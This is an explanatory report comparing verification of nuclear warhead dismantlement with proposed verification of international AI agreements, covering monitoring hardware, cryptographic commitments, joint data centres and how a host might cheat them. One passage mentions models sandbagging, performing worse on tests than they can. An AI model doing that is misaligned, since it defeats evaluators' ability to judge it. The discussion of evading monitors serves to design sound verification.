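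Missing technology matters to some governments. In the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Israel's delegate said that significant gaps remain in the test ban's monitoring system in the Middle East, and listed this among three considerations affecting Israel's ratification. The gaps in verifying warhead dismantlement are much larger. The initialisation problem remains unsolved, and scientists lack a good way to detect explosives in a closed container. If two governments wanted fully verified dismantlement now, they could not have it. But no two governments are asking for it, so the technical gap is not what is stopping them at present.

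The British and Norwegian researchers found that solutions developed without a treaty context may not be deployable under a later treaty. What inspectors need depends largely on what the treaty controls. If it limits a particular type of warhead, they may need templates to tell types apart. If it limits plutonium, they will need to measure mass, which the British–Norwegian instrument cannot do. If it only requires a state to remove its warheads from certain bases, they may not need to identify warheads.

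Russia's delegate told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that Russia opposes developing universal verification tools apart from negotiations on specific agreements. In Russia's view, nobody should start this work without knowing what a treaty will require of its parties. The delegate added that anything experts produced without Russian participation would have no authority for Russia, which would renegotiate the verification arrangements from scratch. The first objection is serious and close to what the British and Norwegians found, but the second is weaker because Russia could resolve it by taking part.

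The best precedent for starting verification research before a treaty comes from the nuclear test ban. The Group of Scientific Experts, which included Soviet and American scientists, began meeting in Geneva in 1976, two decades before the test-ban treaty. They worked out how countries could pool seismic data, tested the method in international trials, and gave negotiators a basis for the monitoring network. But the seismologists had advantages that warhead researchers lack. Underground explosions shake the ground in the same way whatever a treaty's terms, earthquakes provide constant practice, and seismograms do not reveal how to build a bomb.

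The precedent suggests that early research stays useful longest when it doesn't depend heavily on the treaty's terms. Future negotiators can use the finding that a host who has never met inspectors will refuse almost everything, or that a photograph of glitter can reveal a replaced seal. They will probably have to discard specific thresholds, instruments and timetables. People who have worked on several designs will also be able to adapt them, which is a reason to value training above finished equipment.

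### Whether research takes the place of disarmament

Egypt supported the new UN group of verification experts in 2025, but its delegate warned the First Committee that discussions about improving verification could become a distraction, or another pretext for nuclear-weapon states to delay what they have already promised. Egypt considered existing national and international experience, together with the IAEA's inspections, enough to meet future needs. It also pointed out that the resolution's preamble describes political will as the decisive factor.

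Plant gives this objection some support, predicting that verification would become more important to British diplomacy because Britain felt it had so little room for further cuts. A country that has stopped reducing its arsenal can still describe its research at an NPT conference. Britain raised its warhead ceiling two years after Plant wrote, and it has stayed in the International Partnership.

It is much harder to show that the research caused any delay. No government is known to have cancelled a reduction because its scientists had not finished an instrument, and a few million pounds a year is too little to have displaced other work. The United States and Russia, which have by far the most warheads, voted against the new UN group, which would be odd if they saw such research as a convenient excuse for inaction. But a pretext may leave no evidence, since it works by making inaction easier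 to defend.

Plant's advice to the Nordic countries offers a way to tell whether Britain's research is preparation for arms control or cover for inaction. They could make their cooperation depend on whether Britain explains what its research is for, states the political conditions under which it would join an arms control agreement, and designs its new facilities with inspectors in mind. A government that wanted only good publicity would find these steps harder than hosting another exercise, because each would expose it to criticism if it later did nothing.

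### Designs that avoid warhead secrets

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), has proposed several methods in which inspectors confirm something other than whether a secret object is a warhead. That confirmation is the hardest part of verifying dismantlement and causes most of the trouble with information barriers.

One approach is to verify that there are no nuclear weapons where the host says there are none. Inspectors can look inside an empty bunker, or hold a neutron detector beside a container and check that it registers nothing above the natural background. These checks involve no warhead, so they cannot reveal how one is made. New START's inspectors already used radiation detectors in this way. *Lock Them Up* (2017), by Podvig and Javier Serrat, applied the idea to shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe. States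 would move these weapons from their bases to central stores, and inspectors would check that none remained at the bases, without entering the stores.

In 2023 UNIDIR and its partners tested an inspection to confirm the absence of nuclear weapons at a site in Menzingen, Switzerland. A country without nuclear weapons is a realistic place for such a test because a real site would also be expected to hold none. A dismantlement exercise has to use a substitute for the warhead, so it leaves out the object that causes most of the difficulty.

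It is still not easy to prove that a site has no warheads. Suppose a base has 40 bunkers and a cheating host has hidden warheads in two of them. Inspectors who open ten at random have a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two, and opening 20 raises the chance to only 76 per cent. They can open all 40 if the host has no other secrets there, but they cannot open every building in the country. A weapon that uses only uranium would also be hard to detect inside a shielded container. Above all, inspectors who find a base empty still cannot tell whether the warheads were dismantled after they left.

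Another design, which Podvig and Joseph Rodgers called "deferred verification" in a 2017 UNIDIR report, tracks the material. A state declares its total stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium and keeps its weapons in a closed part of the system that inspectors do not enter. Inspectors measure material only after it leaves the closed part, so the host can first melt it into shapes that are not secret. They check the original declaration in full when the state gives up its last weapon and no longer has anything to hide.

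In a hypothetical example, a state declares 3,000 kilograms of plutonium, with 2,000 in the closed part. It later releases 500 kilograms, which inspectors weigh and analyse. The recorded balance in the closed part falls to 1,500 kilograms, though nobody has measured it. Once the closed part is empty, the inspectors' measurements should add up to 3,000 kilograms. If the state actually started with 3,100, it must keep the extra 100 kilograms hidden permanently, while inspectors compare its declaration with records from its reactors.

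Like Heireng and Enger's suggestion, this avoids the initialisation problem, because inspectors never need to know which objects were warheads. But they may not discover a false declaration for decades. Small errors also matter, because an uncertainty of 1 per cent in 3,000 kilograms is 30 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

A further approach lets the accused state choose how to demonstrate compliance. If inspectors doubted that a bunker was empty, for example, the host might open the roof or move the contents outside. START I provides some precedent, since each side could ask the other to display certain weapons in the open for its satellites to see. The host knows which evidence would reveal least, so it can often offer something inspectors would not have thought to request. But this works only if the host wants to be believed, and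 even an honest host may have no convincing evidence that it is free to show. Podvig returned to such alternatives in a 2025 UNIDIR report with Tamara Patton.

None of these methods confirms that a particular warhead no longer exists. A treaty that required the destruction of specific warheads would still need the kind of research that Britain, Norway and the International Partnership have done. But if governments choose commitments that inspectors can check without access to secret information, they may be able to reach an agreement long before anyone builds an information barrier that both sides trust. This weakens the claim that missing technology is preventing an agreement, and gives verification researchers a good reason to study treaty design as well as instruments.

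### From expert groups to resolution 80/53

Two United Nations groups of experts appointed by governments have examined nuclear disarmament verification, the first in 2018 and 2019 and the second in 2022 and 2023. The second group adopted its report by consensus in May 2023, but according to Russia, the report recorded that the experts did not agree on whether to create a permanent technical group. Brazil and Norway nevertheless proposed one in October 2025.

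The General Assembly adopted their text as resolution 80/53 on 1 December 2025, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces its terms. The UN Secretary-General will choose 21 experts from governments' nominees. They will serve in a personal capacity, and their conclusions will not bind their governments in later negotiations. They will hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029, then report to the Assembly, which may extend their work. The suggested topics range from declarations and the removal of deployed warheads to the closure of weapons plants, a wider scope than anything the UK–Norway Initiative attempted.

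*Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by the disarmament advocacy group Reaching Critical Will, gives the Assembly's vote as 170 in favour, two against and two abstaining. The First Committee had approved the text on 31 October by 167 to two, also with two abstentions. The UN's official record of the committee vote names the countries.

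| Country | Committee vote | Reasons its diplomats gave |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Work should wait for a specific negotiation; governments had not agreed to create the group; the UN is short of money |
| United States | Against | The group would cost too much |
| Iran | Abstained | Membership rules were narrow and unclear, could politicise the group and neglected fair geographical distribution |
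| Israel | Abstained | Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation |
| India | In favour, but against two paragraphs | Members should be government experts, work by consensus and answer to the Conference on Disarmament |

China, France, Pakistan and Britain also voted in favour, so five of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the group. North Korea does not appear in the record of the vote. France's delegate attached a reservation, stressing that the experts' conclusions could not bind any country and that the parties to a future treaty would negotiate its verification themselves. This is a milder form of the Russian position, because France still thinks the preparation worthwhile, while Russia thinks it a waste of money.

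The American objection is harder to assess. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), its diplomats wrote that they shared the goal of stronger verification but were concerned about "extensive costs". Brazil had tried to address this concern by postponing the group's first meeting until 2027, so that the group would need no money from the 2026 budget. The diplomats also seemed to have a broader doubt, as they argued that disarmament does not suffer from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" and blamed Russia and China for refusing to engage in meaningful arms control. The vote was notable because the United States had helped to found the International Partnership 11 years earlier.

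The two votes against the resolution matter because they came from the countries with the largest arsenals. Russia has also announced that it will not participate. The most useful vote in favour may be China's. China abstained on the paragraph that lets experts record their disagreements, but supported the resolution as a whole. If Chinese scientists join the group, they will regularly discuss these problems with scientists from non-nuclear-weapon states, which they have hardly done before.

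### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2025), expired in February 2026. The two sides had stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Inspections never resumed because relations between the two governments had collapsed, not because of any fault in the detectors or procedures, which had worked for nine years.

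Nothing has replaced the treaty. At the UN in October 2025, Japan sponsored a resolution that for the first time called for talks among the three countries with the largest arsenals. It passed by 145 votes to five, but Russia and China voted against it and the United States abstained. China's delegate objected to grouping China with the other two and argued that the wording would help "a certain nuclear superpower" avoid its responsibilities. American diplomats supported the call for talks but said they abstained because of other parts of the text, including references to gender and development goals. They also accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War. The 2026 NPT Review Conference then failed, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had.

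These events make it harder to design verification for a particular treaty, because nobody can tell whether the next treaty will cover two countries or three, or whether it will apply to deployed warheads, stored warheads or nuclear material. They also remove one of the few sources of practical experience, since American and Russian inspectors no longer visit each other's bases. The UN group's most attainable objective may therefore be to preserve knowledge about verification within the UN. Much of what researchers have learned since Field Test 34 is in reports that few diplomats have read, or in the memories of people close to retirement.

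## How proposals for verifying AI agreements in advance compare

Since about 2023, researchers have proposed developing ways to check limits on powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems before countries negotiate them. Britain, Norway and the International Partnership prepared for a treaty on warheads in much the same way. Work of this kind, on either subject, is anticipatory verification research.

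AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the weights along the way. An agreement might cap the computing used in one training run, ban certain training data, or require a finished model to pass safety tests.

An inspector visiting a data centre could not tell whether its owner was following rules on which computations are permitted, because permitted and banned computations leave no distinguishing physical traces. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with uranium, where inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by how highly it is enriched.

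### From the first arguments to designs

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baker examined the successes and failures of nuclear verification and concluded in 2023 that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear checks governments had already managed. Researchers would first have to focus on things inspectors can verify, chiefly chips, and develop the technical methods and institutions.

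Governments have verified nuclear agreements mostly by counting missiles and launchers, and they have never confirmed the dismantling of a warhead under a treaty. Finding out what a chip is computing is more like confirming dismantlement than counting launchers, so Baker's comparison with nuclear verification is less reassuring than it sounds.

In 2024 Akash Wasil and several colleagues published case studies of existing inspectorates, looking at how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, had dealt with countries that broke the rules. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) summarises these studies.

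Several long reports in 2025 described devices and procedures for monitoring data centres. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology. In November, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and British researchers. It discusses how to turn broad safety goals into claims that can be checked, and how the United States and China might do research on verification that both would trust. It adds that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

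### The Oxford design

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, contains one of the most detailed designs. Harack, Trager and colleagues designed it to work even in unfavourable conditions. They assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres, that better algorithms may get far more out of the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI, and that a treaty may have to cover even those secret uses. The British and Norwegian planners made an easier assumption, that the host was honest, but they tried their procedures out on people, which the Oxford researchers have yet to do.

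Some agreements would need little new technology to verify. If countries pool money or chips for a shared project, the institution that runs it can show its members how it uses those resources. Harack and colleagues consider rules about what data centres compute to be unverifiable today, but expect them to be verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

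Their design concentrates on chips because chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, so inspectors can find them and attach controls to them. It has three main parts:

- Special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre, for example in the networking equipment. It records what passes between the chips, without showing the content to inspectors.
- A neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard together. The host sends secret code, data and weights there in encrypted form, the centre checks them against the rules, and only the result comes out.
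- Inspection and continuous monitoring of the hardware in both places, so that neither side can rewire it or bypass the recorders.

The link between the two sites is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. Inspectors can hold the string without learning the data, and if the host later produces the data, anyone can check that it is the same data the string was computed from.

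Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses "confidential computing", a feature of some leading AI chips that lets several parties run a computation on private data and see only the result. Because the feature already exists, data centres could start using it quickly, although the researchers still want to know how well it resists the most capable attackers. The other adds new recording devices to the network. It relies on mature technology, but the researchers say many questions about its difficulty, cost and timing remain open. A data centre could use both, so that a flaw in the chips would not also defeat the network devices.

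### Chips, inspections and declarations

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of large collections of chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Ruling out undeclared uses includes accounting for everything known data centres do and finding any data centres that a country has hidden. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a country that cheated would have to defeat several at once. One layer uses functions built into the chips, and another uses separate devices, some of which engineers could add to existing chips.

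Other designs would enforce rules instead of only checking compliance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes programmable devices called FlexHEGs, which would block computations that an agreement bans. It suggests that the US government give the chipmaker NVIDIA a defence contract to speed up work on such hardware, and use emergency production powers to make the company prioritise that contract.

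*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers a cruder approach, limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Chips that train a large model together must constantly share results, whereas answering users' questions takes much less traffic between groups of chips. A slow connection would therefore hinder large training runs but leave ordinary use mostly unaffected. The limit would be much less effective if developers learned to train models over slow connections, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

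In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess countries' nuclear programmes. Of three examples, Krawec rates a public database of open information as the most feasible. The IAEA's version gathers news, research papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. An AI version could track new models and chip shipments without anybody's permission. Krawec ranks voluntary reports by developers second and confidential inventories of every chip and cable in a data centre last, because the inventories would need an international body with the power to demand them.

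| Measure | How soon, according to its proponents |
|---|---|
| Public database of open information | Soon, given funding; needs no government's consent (Krawec) |
| Confidential computing | Already on some leading chips (Harack and colleagues) |
| New monitoring devices outside the chip | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
| New functions inside the chip | Several years before such chips make up a meaningful share of the total (Harack and colleagues) |
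| Full system for checking data centre rules | A few years of intense work (Harack and colleagues) |
| Confidential hardware inventories | Only after countries create an authority to receive them (Krawec) |

The estimate of several months covers designing, building and installing a device, and the nuclear experience suggests that establishing trust in it takes longer. Britain and Norway had two working prototypes within about two years of agreeing to build them. Seven years later they still had not settled how inspectors could trust the instrument in a host's building. A network recorder would face the same difficulty, and the host would have far more information to protect than one spectrum.

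None of the more ambitious tools is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This resembles Podvig's idea of checking that a bunker is empty. Confirming that a data centre is switched off is much easier than finding out what it is computing. But leaving a bunker empty disrupts little, while shutting down a data centre would also stop everything else it does. Better tools would let the owner switch it back on for permitted work.

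### A training run and a warhead

The Oxford design closely resembles an information barrier, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a treaty caps the computing used in any training run and bans training on a list of documents about biological weapons. The host declares that a model came from a 90-day run that obeyed both rules.

During the run, a device on the network takes each block of data, *x*, adds a secret random number, *r*, and calculates a commitment

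*c* = *H*(*x*, *r*)

where *H* is a hash, the kind of calculation the teams at Jülich used to protect their photographs. The inspectors receive only *c*. The random number matters because, without it, inspectors who suspected that the host had used a particular document could hash that document themselves and look for a match.

After the run, the host sends the data and the random numbers to the joint data centre, which recalculates the commitments. If they match the originals, these are the data that crossed the network during the run. The centre can then search them for banned documents and add up the computing used. It also has to confirm that these data produced the declared weights, because the host might have fed in other data through a cable that the devices did not cover.

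To do that, the centre repeats parts of the training. Suppose the host saved the weights at 1,000 points, dividing the run into 1,000 equal segments, and used hidden data in ten of them. If the centre repeats 100 segments chosen at random, it has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. Repeating 300 raises the chance to 97 per cent. But if the centre has a tenth as many chips as the host used, repeating 100 segments takes 90 days, as long as the original run, and repeating 300 takes 270 days. The parties would have to choose between an expensive centre, a slow check and a weaker one.

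The repeated segments may not match exactly even if the host is honest. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, and these small differences can grow over a long calculation. The two sides would have to agree on a fixed order or a tolerance. A tolerance involves the same trade-off between false alarms and successful fakes as warhead templates do.

| | Warhead behind an information barrier | Training run in a joint data centre |
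|---|---|---|
| Host's claim | The container holds plutonium above an agreed grade | The run stayed under the cap and used no banned data |
| Link between the claim and the object | Seals and tags on the container | Commitments recorded during the run |
| What the equipment receives | A gamma-ray spectrum | The code, data and weights |
| What inspectors see | A green or red light | A pass or fail for each rule |
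| What the result leaves out | Whether the object is a warhead, and warheads kept elsewhere | Computing that no device recorded |

AI inspectors have some advantages over warhead inspectors. The commitments date from the run, so the host cannot substitute different data later, the way it could substitute a decoy for a warhead. The centre can also repeat a test on an exact copy of the data, but nobody can measure a warhead again once it has been dismantled.

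Rehearsals of AI verification could also be much more realistic than the nuclear ones. Britain and Norway had to use cobalt in place of plutonium because the real object was secret. AI researchers can train an ordinary model on public data, put it through the whole procedure, and ask the team playing the host to cheat. The data and weights would be the same kind as in a real inspection, although a trial on a few chips wouldn't reveal the problems of running thousands.

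A leak from the joint data centre would be far worse, however, than a leak from an information barrier. A leaking barrier would give inspectors a spectrum, from which they might work out a pit's composition and perhaps its size, but they would still have to obtain plutonium and build a weapon. Anyone with enough chips could immediately run a model whose weights were stolen from the data centre. Harack and colleagues therefore list how to keep such a centre's data "robustly safe from all actors" among the problems that still need research.

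Even honest pass-or-fail answers reveal information, and inspectors who can ask the centre 1,000 yes-or-no questions of their choice can learn up to 1,000 bits. That is far less than a model contains, but it is enough to find out whether the host used particular documents. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance or limit their number, for the same reason that inspectors must not be able to reset the threshold on a plutonium test.

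Tests of what a model can do create a further problem, because inspectors would want to keep some of them secret so that the host could not train the model to pass. But the host would have to let an unknown program examine its most valuable secrets, and that program might be written to extract them. A secret test would be the kind of "black box" that American weapons scientists want to keep out of warhead instruments. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping only the test content secret, making the infrastructure open, and developing "meta-evaluations" to show that a private test does what its owner claims. They concede that these may never be perfect.

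A pass would also be harder to interpret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and argues that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful result before it happens. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of dangerous abilities, but experts do not yet agree on how to interpret what they find. A model might also perform worse in a test than it can, which AI researchers call sandbagging, whereas plutonium behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. The joint centre could therefore check how much computing a run had used more reliably than whether the resulting model was safe.

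### Companies' secrets and outside inspectors

A government owns its warhead secrets and can decide which ones to risk, but the secrets of an advanced AI model usually belong to a company, which worries about commercial rivals as well as foreign states. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to persuade or compel its companies to cooperate, and they might object to different disclosures than its generals would.

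An assessment from late 2026 gives some idea of how company secrecy works in practice. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence and kept the right to remove non-public information from the published account. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

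The Norwegian hosts in 2009 had also read inspectors' notes before releasing them. But METR's staff were allowed to see secrets, whereas on Britain's reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Norwegian inspector could never see those of a warhead. This access made METR's own judgement better informed but did less for everyone else, because a reader who cannot see the evidence has to trust the assessor. An American company's customers might do so, but a Chinese government would have little reason to, just as countries without nuclear weapons had little reason to accept an instrument that only Britain and the United States had approved. A joint data centre has an advantage for a treaty between rivals because each side can check how the result was produced.

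No treaty divides countries into those that may know how to build advanced AI models and those that may not, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. A country with no leading AI company can still train small models, take monitoring devices apart and look for ways to cheat. Its scientists could do much of the research that Norway could do only with substitutes. Money, expertise and companies' consent are serious obstacles, but a government can address them without changing a treaty.

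The difference would shrink if armed forces became the main users of the most advanced AI. Their models might contain military secrets, and the chips might sit beside other classified equipment. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military hardware so that they can admit inspectors later. Plant gave Britain similar advice about designing its nuclear buildings.

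### Counting chips and copying models

A treaty can limit the number of warheads because each warhead is one object in one place. An AI model's weights are a file that whoever hosts the model can copy to any number of places. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes from this and from the possibility of secret training runs that AI development is "fundamentally unverifiable".

If a treaty required a country to delete a model, inspectors could watch the deletion but could never show that no other copy existed. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no treaty can recall them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that the spread of published weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. But training a leading model, or running it for millions of users, still takes many chips, which cannot be copied as weights can.

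*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. This makes chip smuggling harder to stop, but it matters less for finding a secret programme, since a warhead's radiation is also undetectable from a distance and a warhead fits in any bunker. A large data centre needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, which other countries can look for with satellites and by tracking investment in power supplies. Hidden warheads may well be harder to find than one very large hidden data centre.

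Many small sites would be much harder to find. Harack and colleagues expect training across scattered data centres to become practical, and they warn that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A treaty would be easier to carry out if it left out gaming chips, which shops sell to the public, but this would create a loophole.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty faced a milder form of the same difficulty. The Soviet Union had to scrap its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked so similar from outside that inspectors needed a special way to tell them apart. In a 2024 work described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hickey draws the lesson that developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish. For example, the parties could allow large training runs only in registered buildings. Inspectors could then treat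 a large run anywhere else as a violation without working out its purpose.

### Trust in the devices

Both sides of an AI agreement would need to trust the monitoring hardware, just as both sides of a warhead treaty must trust an information barrier. Functions built into AI chips are a poor starting point because the chips come from companies such as NVIDIA in the United States and Huawei in China, so the inspectors' equipment would come from one party's industry. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the full structure of a leading chip without destroying it.

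Separate devices avoid some of this because they do not need the most advanced technology. Two rival countries could make them together in an older factory, using parts large enough to examine. The Princeton team used a processor from the 1970s in its warhead instrument for a similar reason.

Random selection is also more useful when there are many devices. If a treaty needs 5,000 identical recorders and the host has secretly altered 50, inspectors who take apart 200 have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device. With the ten copies of a warhead instrument considered earlier, a host that altered two had only a 53 per cent chance of being caught. But a host that needs to alter only one recorder, perhaps on a critical cable, has a 96 per cent chance of escaping the same search of 200. The network should therefore have overlapping recorders, so that the host cannot hide a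 whole computation by altering a single device.

### Treaty terms and the speed of change

Britain and Norway concluded that nobody can finish designing an instrument for verifying warheads before there is a treaty. The design of tools for verifying AI agreements also depends on treaty terms. Verifying a cap on computing requires counting operations, verifying a ban on dangerous data requires searching for that data, and verifying a safety standard requires running tests. Harack and colleagues expect political choices, including how much certainty governments want and what they will pay for it, to decide which methods governments can use.

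Commitments depend much less on the terms of an agreement. A device can record a commitment to any block of data, whatever rule later applies to it. If a company began recording its training runs now and kept the data, inspectors could check those runs years later against a rule that does not exist today. This is close to the "deferred verification" that Podvig and Rodgers proposed for plutonium, and it has a similar weakness. Inspectors might discover a false record only long after it had done harm.

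AI also changes much faster than plutonium. British and Norwegian scientists could spend eight years on one plutonium attribute without their instrument becoming obsolete, because the gamma rays that plutonium gives off did not change.

A test of AI models could go out of date while governments were still negotiating it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. If, to take a hypothetical rate, the length of task a model can complete grew tenfold every year, and governments took two years to agree on a test, models could by then handle tasks a hundred times as long as when negotiations began.

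Caps on computing would last longer than tests, but they would still need revision. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every year, after three years a cap would allow models that had once needed eight times the permitted computing. Monitoring hardware should age more slowly. Harack and colleagues expect new kinds of chip to take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total, so recorders fitted to today's data centres would have time to be useful. This favours putting long-term effort into recorders, seals and inspection procedures, and treating the tests run in the joint data centre as replaceable.

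### What governments are asking for

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on AI and said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, will propose international standards and offer its expertise to other countries.

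The announcement also mentions £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It gives no separate figure for verifying international agreements, but even a small share of that £500 million would exceed the £2–3 million a year that Britain spent on warhead verification.

American companies have accepted outside checks in principle. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed in September 2026 on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

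This is more immediate demand than warhead verification has had for years. But neither initiative yet requires the kind of verification that Harack and colleagues designed, because the American standards are voluntary and Britain has proposed principles without a numerical limit to verify. An independent expert who checks a company's safety measures is closer to a financial auditor than to an arms inspector. Rival governments would need monitoring hardware and a joint data centre only if they agreed to limit something and did not trust each other to comply.

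Britain is also trying to lead on a technology in which other countries are stronger. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Britain's warhead research had a similar weakness. It attracted partners, but the two countries with the largest arsenals did not open negotiations on dismantlement.

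### What the nuclear record supports

The history of nuclear verification gives AI researchers good reasons to start early. Trusted electronics, workable access rules and trained people took much longer to develop than radiation detectors, and AI inspectors will need all three. If researchers waited for a treaty, governments would have to leave it unverified for years or accept rushed equipment, while the models it covered kept improving. Early exercises also let researchers find ordinary faults before a real dispute. In a mock inspection at Jülich, an unchecked laptop spoiled the evidence from the most important seal.

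Harack and colleagues add that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options near the end of the Cold War and eventually made agreements such as the INF Treaty possible. This is a fair precedent for verification helping willing governments reach an agreement, but it does not show that the methods made them willing. Harack and colleagues also say that without political will, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

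The case for early work on verification may be even stronger for AI than for warheads. States have often reduced their arsenals without verification, but a pause in AI training that relied on today's verification tools might require whole data centres to shut down. Monitoring devices that allowed permitted work to continue would greatly reduce what states give up by joining an agreement, which a warhead detector cannot do for a disarmament treaty.

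*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a further reason, based on work by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare. A country needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the rival may prefer an arms race to revealing its military secrets. The problem is worse for technologies that are mixed in with a country's other activities, and the paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that a treaty limited to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, has better prospects because the benefits could be large enough to justify exposing some secrets. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a joint data centre that reveals only compliance would remove one of the main obstacles to agreement.

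There is evidence against expecting that result. The Trilateral Initiative ended without an agreement even though its experts considered its technical solutions adequate. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. START I scored 58.7 and the INF Treaty 53.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.8. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. Washington and Moscow could each demand strict checks because each had as much to gain and to inspect as the other.

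The scores come from a two-day research event, and Wan and colleagues chose how much weight to give each feature, so the exact numbers mean little. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also fits their explanation poorly: it scored 48.8 even though only Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. But the broader finding is consistent with the history of warhead verification. Wan and colleagues expect reporting requirements and inspections triggered by particular events to carry over to AI agreements, but think deep access to models and training data will be much harder to obtain.

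Governments should pay for the joint data centre if fear of exposing secrets is the main obstacle. If the obstacle is instead that one side has less to gain from a limit, even a perfect data centre will go unused until diplomats change the bargain. The warhead programmes cannot show which obstacle is the main one for AI, because no two governments have ever wanted a dismantlement treaty and also had an instrument they both trusted.

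Inspectors also cannot force a country to comply when they find a violation. Wasil describes how the IAEA's reports of Iran's secret nuclear work led to sanctions and then to the 2015 deal, from which the United States withdrew three years later. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons ban, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. The United States, China and Russia all hold vetoes there. If monitoring at a joint data centre showed that an American or Chinese company had broken a limit on training, the Security Council could act only if the company's own government allowed it.
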